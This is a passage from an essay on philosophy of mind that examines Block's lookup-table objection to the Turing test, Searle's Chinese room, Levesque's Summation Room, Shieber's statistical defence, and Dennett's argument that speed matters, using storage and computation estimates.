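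This reply works against a definition that demands endless conversation, but it makes people and the table look more alike than they are. Both are finite, but a person can talk for decades, whereas a table in the best store that physics allows would run out of entries after the judge had typed 60 to 90 words, which is too few for an ordinary test.

### Adding "without exponential explosion" to the definition

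The most direct way to use the table's size against Block is to add a resource limit to the definition of intelligence. The AI researchers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had described the task of intelligence as averting "the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". One might therefore define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly in a way that averts this explosion. Dennett pressed this point on Block at a 1978 conference and said he accepted the amended definition.

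Block first observes that anyone who accepts the amended definition is agreeing with him, because it puts a condition on a system's internal processing, as his psychologism requires.

He then asks what "averts" means. It could mean *postpones for long enough*, so that the system's methods would become unmanageable on a very long task, but the tasks it actually faces are short enough. For example, a chess player might examine every possible line three moves deep, though doing the same thirty moves deep would be hopeless. Or it could mean *avoids altogether*, so that the system uses no methods that would become unmanageable on longer tasks.

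Block argues that both readings have problems. If a system need only postpone the explosion, his machine, or some variant of it, may do so until a reasonable test is over, and would then count as intelligent under the definition. If a system must avoid explosive methods, the definition may exclude people, because human minds may use such methods and, like many AI programs, manage only because the problems they meet are small enough.

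The storage limits in the previous section count against Block's claim about postponing the combinatorial explosion. Even under generous assumptions, a pure table can postpone it for no more than a few minutes of typed conversation. A defender of the amended definition can therefore choose the reading that admits people and excludes the table. Block can save his claim only by turning to the variants that combine stored conversations with ways of saving memory, but those are different from the machine that everyone agrees is stupid.

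His point that the amendment gives up behaviourism holds on both readings. One could try to give up less by replacing the condition on search with a limit on the machine's physical size, which a judge could check without opening it. No machine the size of a house could converse well for an hour using a table alone. But the definition would still not be about behaviour only. Block would also call the limit ad hoc, as he does the condition on search, because its only purpose is to exclude one counterexample, and somebody may think of another that it doesn't exclude.

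### A machine that simulates every particle of a person

Block himself imagines a computer that begins with the position, velocity and charge of every elementary particle in your body at one moment. It calculates how the particles move, including the effect of light from the screen on your typing fingers, and controls a robot that does whatever you would have done. The robot behaves as you do when you are doing philosophy, but according to Block the computer is only calculating the paths of particles, not doing philosophy.

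The simulation involves no combinatorial explosion as the test gets longer. The computer solves the same equations over and over, so if it can simulate you for an hour, the same machine may be able to simulate you for a decade. The amended definition therefore does not exclude it.

Storage would not be the main obstacle to this machine either. A human body contains roughly 7 × 10²⁷ atoms, and a thousand bits for each comes to about 10³¹ bits, far fewer than the 10¹²⁰ the universe might hold. But Block allows that perhaps no computer could calculate such complicated interactions, even under Newton's mechanics, which he assumes for convenience. He therefore describes two more plausible machines. One simulates your neurons, and the other simulates your psychology using some adequate theory from the distant future.

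Block suggests that the last of these doesn't think by imagining a very small person inside the robot's head. In a reversal of Searle's setup, this person speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese that describes your psychological mechanisms. Someone asks the robot, "Who is your favorite philosopher?" The person receives a description of the sounds, works out from the manual that you would make the noise "Heraclitus", and has the robot make it. He understands neither the question nor the answer. Block asks why we should think that the robot has any thoughts if a computer does the same job.

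Block says only that these machines are "arguably" unintelligent, and that he lacks the space to argue the point fully. He also warns that intuitions about little people in heads are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone. In an example from the philosopher William Lycan, a person shrunk to the size of a molecule inside someone's brain would see molecules bouncing about, and might well conclude that nobody there was having any experiences.

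So as Block moves away from the table, his examples get easier to build, but people agree less about whether they are intelligent. Almost everyone agrees that the table is unintelligent, but it cannot exist. Somebody might one day build a machine that simulates a person's neurons or psychology, but many people would say that such a machine thinks. They would reject these further examples and have only the impossible table left to answer.

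### Whether an impossible machine refutes the Turing test

The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, in the collection by Epstein and colleagues, accept for the sake of argument that the table does not think. They deny that this refutes Turing, because he did not define thinking. In a 1952 BBC broadcast he said that he didn't want to give a definition, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that thinking was "a sort of buzzing" in his head. In the 1950 paper he had already allowed that a machine might think but fail his test because it thought in a very unhuman way, so passing can't be part of what thinking means.

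Copeland and Proudfoot compare the statement "if a machine does well in the test, it thinks" with a definition of "bachelor" as an unmarried man of marriageable age. A definition has to hold in every possible world, so if Turing had been defining thinking, a possible world with an enormous, fast lookup table would refute him. But they find no evidence that he claimed the statement was true beyond the actual world, where nobody can build such a table. He didn't need to claim more, because he wanted a test for real machines.

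They support this with an exchange from the same broadcast. The mathematician Max Newman remarked that it would take only an hour or two to write a routine that analysed every possible variation of chess, if one didn't mind its taking thousands of millions of years to run. Turing replied that this "time factor" was the question that would involve all the real technical difficulty. He was encouraged that brains solve such problems in a reasonable time. Copeland and Proudfoot infer that he would have said that nobody could build the table, and that if somebody did, it would not be imitating a brain, because it would take thousands of millions of years to do what a brain does in minutes.

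The figure of thousands of millions of years comes from Newman's remark about chess, and how well it fits a lookup table depends on the table's design. A machine that read through a list of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations at a billion a second would need 10¹⁴⁹¹ seconds, which is vastly longer. A machine that stored the conversations as a tree would follow only one branch at each remark, so most of the delay would be the time a signal takes to cross the store, which is billions of years if the store is the size of the observable universe. The conclusion that the machine would be too slow to pass holds for both designs.

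Even if Turing offered no definition of thinking, his claim may still be open to Block's objection. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes success in the test as, for Turing, a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, and therefore not a definition. But a condition can be sufficient in two ways. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried because of what the words mean. Breathing is sufficient for being alive, an example Copeland uses in introducing Turing's paper, but this could be regarded as a fact about living things and not about words. A machine that could never be built can refute a claim of the first sort but not the second. Turing is therefore protected by the lack of evidence that he meant the first sort. Proudfoot argues more generally, in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, that Block's machine doesn't refute any reading on which success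 is not *logically* sufficient for intelligence. One such reading is the philosopher James Moor's view that passing is simply good evidence.

McDermott agrees that Turing didn't mean to define thinking but says he doesn't see "what difference the possible worlds make". They help distinguish a claim about what thinking is from a claim about how to detect it in our world. A smoke alarm can be an excellent test for fire even though we can imagine a world full of alarms that go off for no reason, and its reliability doesn't show that fire is a kind of noise. In the same way, Turing's test can be a good test for thinking in our world even if thinking is something other than the ability to pass it.

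Block's argument therefore fails as an objection to using the Turing test on real machines, but it still works against the view he set out to refute, that intelligence is just the capacity for sensible conversation. The argument doesn't depend on whether Turing would have accepted that view.

Size and speed do not affect Searle's argument, because he denies the claim that Copeland and Proudfoot keep for Turing. In his chapter for Epstein and colleagues, Searle accepts the test as a way of finding out whether a machine has successfully imitated human behaviour, but objects to treating a pass as conclusive proof of thought. His counterexample is an ordinary computer running whatever program passes. Such a computer could exist in the actual world, and the man in the room only helps us see what it lacks.

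Copeland and Proudfoot accordingly answer Searle by saying that his argument is invalid, an objection that doesn't depend on storage or speed. If a clerk has not filed for bankruptcy, it doesn't follow that the organisation the clerk works for hasn't. Likewise, if the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the room doesn't. They do not claim that the room understands Chinese, only that Searle has not shown that it doesn't.

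To close this gap, Searle had the clerk memorise the rulebook, which leaves no organisation outside him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland responds that something inside the clerk's head might understand Chinese even though the clerk does not. Copeland says that parts of our brains solve tensor equations so that we can catch cricket balls, though most people who catch them couldn't solve such an equation. Searle's answer to the two-subsystems version applies here too. He would say that a part of the clerk that only matches shapes can't learn what they mean, however many or few it matches.

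## The view that only a program that really computes could pass

Searle says that he could memorise the whole rulebook and still not understand a word of Chinese. Some computer scientists reply that this depends on what is in the rulebook. Someone who had memorised Block's lookup table would only be retrieving replies, but no such table could exist. If every rulebook that could exist requires its user to work out the replies, and if working them out is what a speaker of Chinese does, then Searle may be wrong that he would not understand Chinese.

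The computer scientist Levesque (2009) makes the most detailed case for this view in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* He sorts possible rulebooks into two types. Someone who memorises a Type 1 book can produce fluent Chinese without having learned the language, whereas someone who memorises a Type 2 book learns Chinese in the process. A Type 2 book is easy to describe. Its preface, in English, could tell the reader to translate each message into English using the later pages, think of a reply, and translate the reply back. The later pages would be a very large manual of characters, grammar and examples.

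Levesque admits that this book doesn't help defenders of strong AI. It connects the Chinese character for "dog" to an English word that the reader already understands, whereas a computer would need a book for Chinese as a first language. Searle needs a Type 1 book, and Levesque claims that there are none. Levesque thinks nobody knows enough about what a rulebook for Chinese would contain to prove this directly, so he turns to a simpler skill.

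### The Summation Room

The person in Levesque's *Summation Room* does not know how to add. People outside hand in a sheet with twenty ten-digit numbers, and he has to hand back their sum, which has at most twelve digits.

Book A is a lookup table. It has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person turns to the chapter that matches the first number on the sheet, then to the section that matches the second, and carries on until he has used all twenty. He then copies out the single number he finds there. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that this person is not adding, any more than he would be if he phoned a friend for the answer. Memorising the book would not change that, even though an observer would see him look at the numbers, think for a while and write down the right sum.

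So far this is Searle's argument with sums in place of Chinese. But Book A has (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Even if the universe had 10¹⁰⁰ atoms, as Levesque allows, rather than the usual estimate of 10⁸⁰, every atom would have to store 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. A book with only 10²⁰ entries, about as many as Levesque thought anyone could store in 2009, would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of covering a random sheet.

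Block's table has the same defect, but its numbers are based on an hour of conversation, while the whole question here fits on one page. Two hundred random digits carry about 664 bits of information, roughly as much as 130 words of English by Shieber's estimate.

### Adding with a ten-by-ten table

Book B is about the length of a pamphlet. It contains a ten-by-ten table, with rows and columns labelled 0 to 9, and four procedures.

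- PROC1 takes two digits and returns the two-digit entry where the row for one meets the column for the other. For 7 and 8 it returns 15.
- PROC2 takes one digit, N, and a three-digit running total, ABC. The person looks up N and C and calls the answer PQ. He looks up P and B and calls the answer RS. He looks up A and R and calls the answer UV. The new total is VSQ.
- PROC3 applies PROC2 to the twenty digits of a column, one after another.
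- PROC4 applies PROC3 to the ten columns from right to left. After each column the person writes down the last digit of the total and carries the other two into the next column. After the leftmost column he writes down all three.

Suppose the rightmost column of the sheet reads 7, 8, 5, 9, 6, 4, 3, 8, 7, 9, 2, 6, 5, 8, 9, 1, 7, 4, 6, 8. The person starts from 000, and the running totals are 007, 015, 020, 029, 035, 039, 042, 050, 057, 066, 068, 074, 079, 087, 096, 097, 104, 108, 114 and 122. The step from 097 to 104, where the digit is 7, uses every part of PROC2:

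| Look up | Entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| N = 7 and C = 7 | 14 | P = 1, Q = 4 |
| P = 1 and B = 9 | 10 | R = 1, S = 0 |
| A = 0 and R = 1 | 01 | U = 0, V = 1 |

The new total, VSQ, is 104. At the end of the column the person has 122, so he writes 2 as the last digit of his answer and starts the next column from 012. Three digits are always enough for the total, because twenty nines and the largest possible carry add up to 199. The whole sheet takes 600 lookups in a table of 100 entries.

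Levesque claims that someone who memorises Book B really learns to add. Apart from PROC1, this is much the way children learn it at school. He admits that PROC1 is a slight weakness, because adding two single digits feels to him like moving along a number line, not like recalling an entry in a table. He suggests that two identical rulers, one sliding along the other, could replace the table, and he doesn't think the difference matters.

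### How much looking up is compatible with adding

The user of Book B also looks things up, so we need a reason to say that he adds and the user of Book A doesn't. Levesque describes two intermediate books.

Book D works like Book B but takes the columns two at a time, using a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, so its user in effect adds in base 100. Book C's user adds in base ten billion, with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. That is 10²⁰ answers, or about 460 exabytes. The person starts with S = 0 and looks up the sum of S and the first number on the sheet. He writes the leading digit on scrap paper, keeps the other ten digits as the new S, and repeats this for each remaining number. The last S gives the final ten digits of the answer, and a further page of instructions covers the digits on the scrap paper.

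| Book | Entries in the table | Lookups for one sheet |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10²⁰⁰ | 1 |
| C | 10²⁰ | 20, plus the carries |
| D | 10,000 | about 300 |
| B | 100 | 600 |

Levesque counts Books B, C and D as Type 2, so the size of the table can't decide the matter. Strictly speaking, the user of Book B can add only lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Levesque says that we extend him a "courtesy" when we say that he can add. We do so because we see how little would have to change for him to handle a list of any length, perhaps one more page of instructions. The same goes for C and D. Book A can't be extended in this way because its number of pages is fixed.

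The same standard can count against the device in Book C. If the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the person could do it by using the device once, and we would not say that he could add, even if he had memorised all 10²⁰ answers. So the device is part of a method of adding twenty numbers, but it replaces the method when there are only two.

Levesque then asks whether some quite different book could give the right sums without addition. He argues that since nobody can store the answers, the person has to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. If the method uses no other source of information and would work for any list, Levesque thinks we would call it addition, however strange it looked. He gives the example of multiplication. The school method takes about *n*² steps for two numbers of *n* digits. Karatsuba and Ofman published a method in 1962 that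 takes about *n*¹·⁵⁸⁵, which reduces the steps for thousand-digit numbers from about a million to about 57,000. Their method is very different from the one children learn, but everybody agrees that it is multiplication. Levesque concludes that there are no Type 1 books for the Summation Room.

### The step from addition to Chinese

Levesque accepts that people can fake some conversations. A man who only ever says "I love the Yankees!" might pass for a fanatical baseball fan. But Levesque's argument concerns open-ended conversation that goes on as long as necessary, and there he puts the burden of proof on Searle. No Type 1 book exists for the task of giving one twelve-digit answer to one 200-digit message, so he asks why we should expect one for something as complicated as Chinese.

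This comparison is weaker than it looks. Book A is impossible because there are too many possible sheets, not because the rule for sums is complex. That rule is simple, as is the rule for a machine that types every message backwards, however many messages there are. Levesque says that the relation between messages and replies is far more complex in Chinese than in the Summation Room, which is surely true. But counting the possible messages rules out only a table for Chinese, not the more economical methods.

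Being able to add just means getting sums right by a general method, so we count all of those other methods as real addition, and Levesque's result is close to true by definition. Applied to Chinese, the same standard implies that anyone who can reply sensibly to any Chinese message by a general method understands Chinese. Searle denies this, so Levesque can't carry the standard over from addition without further argument.

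Levesque's argument does succeed against readers who find the Chinese room convincing because they picture a phrase book. They take the phrase book to be a clear case of right answers without the ability, but such a phrase book is impossible.

### Ability without meaning

Levesque concedes that someone who memorises Book B may not realise that he is adding. The person may never have heard of addition, and whoever wrote the book could have replaced the digits with unfamiliar symbols so that nothing in it suggested numbers. Levesque thinks the person would still know how to add. He gives the example of Bob, who speaks French, which is Alice's first language. Bob knows how to speak Alice's first language, whether or not he knows that it is hers.

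Searle can agree with nearly all of this. He grants that the man in the room can produce perfect Chinese. In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) says that a real Chinese speaker knows what the symbols mean, while he, in the room, does not. The user of the disguised Book B seems to lack the same kind of knowledge. He turns rows of marks into other rows of marks without knowing that they are sums. If he were given one bag of 38 apples and another of 47, it wouldn't occur to him that the book could help him find the total. Bob is in a much better position, since he knows what French words mean and is missing only a fact about Alice.

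At the start of his paper, Levesque says that he doesn't need to distinguish between knowing how to speak a language, understanding what people say in it, and being intelligent. Ignoring such distinctions does little harm in the case of addition, because we usually care only whether someone gets the sums right, but Searle's argument about Chinese depends on them.

A defender of Levesque could reply that the Summation Room is too narrow a test because its messages contain only digits. A judge who could write anything in Chinese might describe two bags of apples and ask for the total, then ask whether the apples would fit in a teacup. To answer such questions, a rulebook would have to connect the symbols for numbers with the symbols for apples, cups and counting in many ways. Some people think that meaning consists of enough connections of this kind. Searle would say that they only connect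 symbols with other symbols, and that the man who follows the rules still doesn't know which symbol stands for an apple. A test that uses only digits can't help decide between these views.

### The Turing test as an interactive proof

Levesque asks which rulebooks could produce the behaviour. Two years earlier, Shieber asked what a judge could learn about a machine from its behaviour alone. He accepts that Block's machine is conceivable and that passing the Turing test therefore doesn't logically guarantee intelligence. But he thinks a judge can rule out Block's machine just by talking to it, with a tiny chance of error.

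Shieber argues that a pass should show that the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly to anything. One sensible conversation is not enough, because a monkey hitting keys at random could produce one by luck. Block's machine has that capacity for conversations of up to an hour, so Shieber adds that the machine must not need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block had called a similar condition ad hoc. Shieber answers that people object to Block's machine because it has memorised everything, and that forbidding exponential storage is a precise way to rule this out.

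Shieber uses the *interactive proof*, which Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced to computer science in 1985, to connect behaviour with capacity. In such a proof, a verifier questions a prover until she is convinced of some claim, though the prover never shows her a proof in the ordinary sense.

Shieber's example is about graphs, which are sets of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs have the same structure if we can match up their dots so that the lines match too. Suppose Peter, the prover, claims that two very large graphs differ in structure, and Victoria, the verifier, can't check this herself. She tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, scrambles the positions of its dots, and asks Peter which graph it came from. If the graphs differ in structure, he can always work out the answer. If they have the same structure, the scrambled graph could have come from either, and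 he can only guess. The chance that he guesses right *k* times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ, which is less than one in a million after twenty rounds.

In a Turing test the machine takes Peter's place, and the claim is that it can handle conversation in general. Shieber compares the judge to someone throwing darts at random at a black board with one red region. If 75 darts out of 100 land in the red, the region almost certainly covers more than half the board. In the same way, the judge draws *k* conversations at random from all the possible ones and passes the machine if its replies are sensible in more than a share *s* of them. She wants to know whether it could handle more than a share *g* of all conversations, including those she never tries. The chance that a machine passes without reaching *g* is less than

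e^(−*ck*), where *c* = (*s* − *g*)² / (2(1 − *g*))

With a pass mark of 75% and a *g* of 50%, *c* is 1/16, and the chance of error after 100 tests is 1 in 500, as quoted earlier. After 300 tests it is about 1 in 10⁸, although Shieber prints 1 in 10¹⁰. A stricter definition of capacity requires more tests. If the judge sets *g* at 80% and the pass mark at 90%, *c* falls to 1/40, and she needs 250 tests to reduce the chance of error to 1 in 500.

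This statistical step matters because a machine that only had to get through the conversations the judge tried would need very little storage. The storage becomes impossible only when the machine has to be ready for half of all possible conversations. A machine that keeps passing tests too long for a table to cover can't be doing it by looking up stored replies, and by Shieber's estimate, less than a minute of talk is already too long.

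Moor holds that passing is good evidence of intelligence because intelligence is the best explanation of the replies. Shieber doubts that this would satisfy Block, who could say that looking the replies up explains them just as well. A limit on storage gives us a reason to reject the lookup explanation.

Shieber also describes how the method can fail. If the judge keeps to subjects that the machine's makers have prepared, the transcript will impress everybody who reads it, but it is no evidence of a general capacity. People who work on language software call this a "cooked demo". Only the judge knows whether she chose her questions freely, so her conversation convinces only her, and other people have to trust her or run their own test.

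In another of his examples, a six-line program passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other. Block had imagined a chess player who plays two grandmasters and copies each one's moves against the other. The relay program uses almost no storage, so the limit on storage doesn't exclude it. The judge has to make sure nobody outside is supplying the replies, as Levesque does when he rules out phoning a friend.

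The random choice of conversations is also an idealisation, because real judges ask whatever occurs to them. Shieber thinks this can help them, since a judge who notices a weak answer can follow it up. It could also help the machine. If most judges open with the same few subjects, a machine with many stored replies on those subjects will do better in the tests than it would over all possible conversations, and the tiny error rates no longer apply.

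Even when it works, Shieber's method excludes only machines that memorise everything. Block's variants, which mix stored conversations with conversational tricks, need less storage and might not be excluded. Shieber also assumes that a machine with a general capacity and modest storage is intelligent. He doesn't claim to show that the Turing test is a sufficient test of intelligence, only that Block's objection to it fails. He considers Searle's view that no manipulation of symbols could amount to intelligence "too woolly to argue against", and his statistical argument gives no reason to reject it.

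### Refusing to imagine the room

Some critics think we should not accept Searle's imagined room in the first place. *Neural Networks*, a web page by the computer scientist Parberry about his own research, summarizes a chapter he published in 1997. The chapter's main objection to Searle is that he imagines "a world in which computation is free". Parberry had spent years studying how neural networks scale. A network that solves a small problem may need more neurons or time than anyone can provide when the problem grows. Better hardware doesn't necessarily help, because people then want to solve larger problems.

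He took the same view of minds. A program that manipulates symbols might in principle do everything a mind does, but he thought it would probably need too many resources for anyone to design, build or run it. He also thought it unlikely that a computer would ever simulate a brain, mainly because simulating one kind of machine on another is so inefficient. Language models have since shown that a computer can at least hold a fluent conversation at a cost people are willing to pay.

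Parberry's other main proposal, which doesn't depend on that forecast, is that understanding is a way of carrying out the computations of thought with limited resources, so a system could have knowledge but no understanding. Levesque's books would fit this well, since Book A holds all the sums and Book B contains an efficient way of finding them. According to Parberry, philosophy journals rejected his paper for having too much computer science, and computer science journals rejected it for having too much philosophy.

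In *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?*, Šekrst and Skansi (2021) repeat an objection from Parberry's 1994 book that the table in the room grows exponentially with the length of the questions, so a person could not handle it. The objection depends on their assumption, shared by many readers, that Searle's rulebook is a table.

Šekrst and Skansi also distinguish *computing* an answer from *solving* a problem. In their example, a child multiplies 771 by 81. She uses the tables she knows by heart to find that 771 times 80 is 61,680, then adds 771 to get 62,451. If she had memorised every product of two- and three-digit numbers, she would only have to recall the answer, and Šekrst and Skansi say she would not need to solve the problem. Levesque's Book C suggests a qualification. The same child would still be solving a problem if she used her enormous table to multiply six-digit numbers,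 so whether she solves anything depends on whether the table already contains the answer. Šekrst and Skansi also expect a real solution to be elegant, which is harder to judge than whether the method would work for longer lists, as Levesque asks.

In *The Chinese Room*, the cognitive scientist French (2000) argues that we should reject Searle's opening premise, that someone who knows no Chinese could give perfect Chinese answers from inside a room. We can accept some false premises for the sake of argument, such as a thirty-hour working week, but we are entitled to reject others, such as cows being as big as the moon. French thinks Searle's premise is more like the one about cows.

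French argues that a determined questioner could ask about things no rulebook would cover. She could ask how plausible "Flugblogs" is as the name of a breakfast cereal, or whether "Flugly" would suit a teddy bear better than a glamorous film star. She could also ask whether a mouthful of Coca-Cola feels more like pins and needles or like cold water on the head. French reports that people overwhelmingly choose pins and needles. People's answers come from a lifetime of hearing the language and having a human body. The questioner would survey native speakers beforehand and check whether the room's answers fell within the usual range. French thinks only a machine that had lived much as we do could pass.

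French also imagines a question in Chinese that asks whether its own last character would embarrass a shy person, with that character drawn to look obscene but remain legible. A reader of Chinese answers easily. The rulebook would need to allow for every legible distortion of every character, and he says that the combinatorial explosion "brings the house down" around the room.

It does so only if the rules have to list the distortions one by one. Book B deals with 10²⁰⁰ different sheets without listing any of them, and a general method for recognising shapes could likewise deal with distorted characters. French's questions about names and sensations are a better challenge, because it is hard to see how anybody could write down rules for them. But a program can learn rules that nobody wrote down. A language model that has never tasted a soft drink still picks up many such associations from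 the text it learns from.

Levesque raises a different doubt about French's questions. They test whether the room can pass for a native speaker who has lived an ordinary life, but he thinks the dispute is about whether the room understands Chinese. Someone who learned good Chinese abroad might fail many of the questions.

French's refusal also gives Searle much of what he wanted. French notes the irony that if the room is impossible, traditional programs made of explicit symbolic rules can't produce human-like intelligence, a conclusion Searle would welcome. Searle assumes that a perfect program exists because his opponents believe one could, so a defender of strong AI can't answer him by denying that one could.

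Savova and Peshkin (2007), in *Is the Turing Test Good Enough?*, defend the Turing test against Block's lookup table. They read Searle as saying that intelligence involves relating symbols to experience of the world and requires an internal capacity to generalise. They admit that the test doesn't measure the experience, but argue that people's intuitions about whether this matters are unclear. On generalising, they claim that nobody could construct the table and that a suitable test would expose any machine relying on one.

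According to Levesque, they reject the table, whatever its size, because the right replies depend on the natural, social and cultural surroundings, which change, so nobody can fix the entries in advance. A judge could ask about something that happened that morning, for example. Block's team might respond that a person who hadn't seen the news couldn't answer either. An out-of-date table would sound like somebody who had been away, and judges don't usually conclude that such people are machines. The limit on storage is a stronger reason to reject the table.

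### Aaronson's speculation

Aaronson also uses the table's size to argue that anyone who denies that a computer could pass the Turing test has to claim that every program able to pass is exponentially inefficient. He calls this claim a speculation. If it were true, no computer in the observable universe could even simulate a brain.

Aaronson says it would be striking evidence if people could quickly solve *NP-complete* problems, the hardest of the puzzles whose solutions are quick to check. A fast method for any one of them would give fast methods for all such puzzles, including breaking a huge number into its prime factors. But people are worse than computers at factoring. He points out that when theorists call a problem intractable, they generally mean that it is at least as hard for people as for machines.

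So if people are hard to simulate, the difficulty probably lies elsewhere. Writing great poetry might be a different kind of task altogether. In that case no efficient program could even recognise a great poem, because if a program could, writing one would be just another puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. Or people might be better at noticing patterns. We see at once that 1,001 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 1,000 holes, but the puzzle-solving programs that Aaronson describes would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. He replies that anyone who makes this argument has to explain what such patterns are and why no efficient program could ever detect them.

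The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that perhaps an efficient program that passes exists, but finding it would take exponential resources. A computer could then simulate a person, although people might never manage to write the program. The fluency of today's language models is evidence against this version too, since people found those programs in a few years.

A proof of the speculation would have to cover every possible program, including those nobody has thought of. Aaronson saw little hope of one in 2011, when theorists could not prove even P ≠ NP. P versus NP was still open in December 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*). In November, Anthropic and OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP (Aaronson, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, November 2026).

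### Whether efficiency could decide who is conscious

Aaronson also describes how other writers use the table's size to argue against Searle. They reply that Searle's story leads us to imagine a simplistic program, something like the giant table, which would not understand anything but can't exist. To explain how a compact and efficient program could pass the test, they argue, we would have to suppose that it contained representations of abstract concepts, abilities to learn and reason, and other things that we expect to find in a mind.

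Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting because of what it seems to imply. If two machines gave the same answer to every message, one using an exponentially large table and the other an efficient program, only the second would be conscious, and the reason would be its efficiency. He writes that the idea flatters his "complexity-theoretic pride", but he is reluctant to take a position on such a weighty matter.

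Šekrst and Skansi think the difference between exponential and polynomial systems should count as a difference in kind, and that efficiency is necessary for consciousness, at least for certain problems. They don't think efficiency is sufficient, since an ordinary computer easily multiplies ten-digit numbers. They write as if Aaronson had concluded that the gap has metaphysical significance, but he says only that this would follow if the reply to Searle were correct.

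Even that may be too strong. Defenders of the reply can say that the program understands because of its concepts and reasoning, and that its efficiency is only evidence that it has them. Similarly, a person's quick and accurate answers may convince us that she knows a subject, but her knowledge doesn't consist in being quick.

Growth rates are also hard to apply to a single machine. A machine built for a one-hour test has a definite size, which is neither polynomial nor exponential. It has a growth rate only as part of an imagined series of machines for longer and longer tests. We do the same kind of imagining when we credit the user of Levesque's Book B with addition, because we can picture him with longer lists. We know what longer lists of sums would contain, but this is less clear for conversation. Aaronson notes that the Turing test may not make sense at arbitrary lengths, because people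 can only talk for so long. To count economy in favour of a particular machine, it would be better to compare the size of its program in bits with the conversations it can handle.

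## How slowly a person would run the program, and whether speed matters

Even an efficient program can take too long to run by hand, because Searle's man has to perform every step himself. No person could finish running a compact program, and although Block's table would give him almost no work, it could never fit in the universe.

### The time for one word fragment

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, writes its replies one word fragment at a time. It chooses each fragment by combining the text so far with a large set of stored numbers, called parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters uses each one in roughly one multiplication and one addition per fragment, for a total of about 140 billion steps. A person doing one step a second without stopping would need about 4,400 years to produce one fragment.

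The man could at least store the program. At 500 numbers to a page, its parameters would fill about 350,000 volumes of 400 pages, as many as a large library holds. But one step a second is too fast for anyone multiplying four-digit numbers with a pencil. If the steps took twenty seconds on average, each fragment would take nearly 90,000 years. He also has to work through the question before he can answer it, so even at one step a second, a question of 20 fragments and a reply of 50 would take him about 310,000 years.

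Many people working together could run the program faster. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium act as a computer for four hours. Each does small calculations and passes the results on, and the next day they learn that they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. If each student did one step a second, they would have done about 20 million steps, one seven-thousandth of the number the language model needs for a single fragment.

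| Who does the steps | Steps per second | Time for one fragment |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 4,400 years |
| Mickevich's 1,400 students | 1,400 | 3.2 years |
| Everyone alive, about 8.2 billion people | 8.2 × 10⁹ | 17 seconds |
| A fast processor | 10¹⁴ | 1.4 milliseconds |

These times don't include passing results between people or waiting for others to finish, so real crowds would be much slower.

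Even so, the shortage of time is far less severe than the shortage of storage that rules out Block's table. A tireless man doing one step a second since the Big Bang would by now have written about three million fragments, or some two million words. Human lifespans make this impossible, but no law of physics forbids the calculation.

### Whether the man has to keep up

DeBellis, in *Arguing with the Chinese Room*, objects that the room could never answer nearly as fast as a native speaker. If it took far longer than a person would to answer a simple question, a judge would conclude that no person was there. Šekrst and Skansi, following Parberry, make the same objection and add that answering too quickly would also show that the room was not a person. They think this makes the argument pointless, because the argument depends on people outside mistaking the room for a Chinese speaker.

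The man would fail any timed Turing test, because the judge would die long before receiving the first character. But Searle claimed in 1980 that nobody "just looking at my answers" could tell that he knew no Chinese, and the answers would be the same however long they took. His argument also doesn't require the man to take the test. A computer can run the program and pass, and the man can go through the same steps afterwards at his own pace. If the program times its replies, as Aunt Bertha's table had to, the man can write down how long each pause should be without waiting for it.

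The delay weakens the story's power to persuade more than it weakens the argument itself. Searle says he would get very good at following the rules, which suggests someone who answers quickly and can tell us he understood none of the answers. With the language model, producing one fragment would take him more than sixty lifetimes of seventy years. No single person could run the program long enough to finish a reply, so nobody could report from experience what it was like. Searle can stipulate a man who lives long enough, just as he stipulated one with a super memory, but that man would be very unlike us, so we have less reason to trust our guess about what he would say.

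### Dennett's argument that speed is part of intelligence

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that the room's slowness is a real difference between it and a mind. He starts from *Flatland*, a Victorian fantasy about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. One objection to the story was that a flat brain could not work because its nerves would have to cross. Dennett replies that signals could take turns at the crossings, like cars at traffic lights. The flat brain could then have any connections in principle, but it would be slow. A creature that cannot work out what is going on around it in time to look after itself, he argues, is not intelligent in practice.

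Dennett argues that speed matters relative to the surroundings. If everything that mattered to a creature happened a hundred times more slowly, it could think a hundred times more slowly and be no worse off. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other and made of beer cans and string. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the world. On his view, we may therefore call the fast one a mind but not the slow one. He denies that some mysterious effect appears above a critical speed.

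Searle attacked the claim that any system running the right program understands. Dennett instead claims that a suitably programmed computer has a mind provided it runs fast enough to deal with the world through a body's senses and limbs. The man in the room does not meet that condition, so his failure to understand Chinese is no evidence against Dennett. But Dennett has conceded that running the program is not enough by itself, since the speed of the hardware also matters. He compares a "right program" that runs too slowly to missile-defence software that works out how to intercept a missile long after it has landed.

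Searle told Dennett in a letter that "control powers by themselves are irrelevant". In Searle's view, a robot could cope with the world as quickly as we do and still have no mental life. Dennett answers that this leaves no way to tell from the outside who has a mind. For all we could tell, he argues, only right-handed people have minds, and left-handed people's brains merely imitate their control powers.

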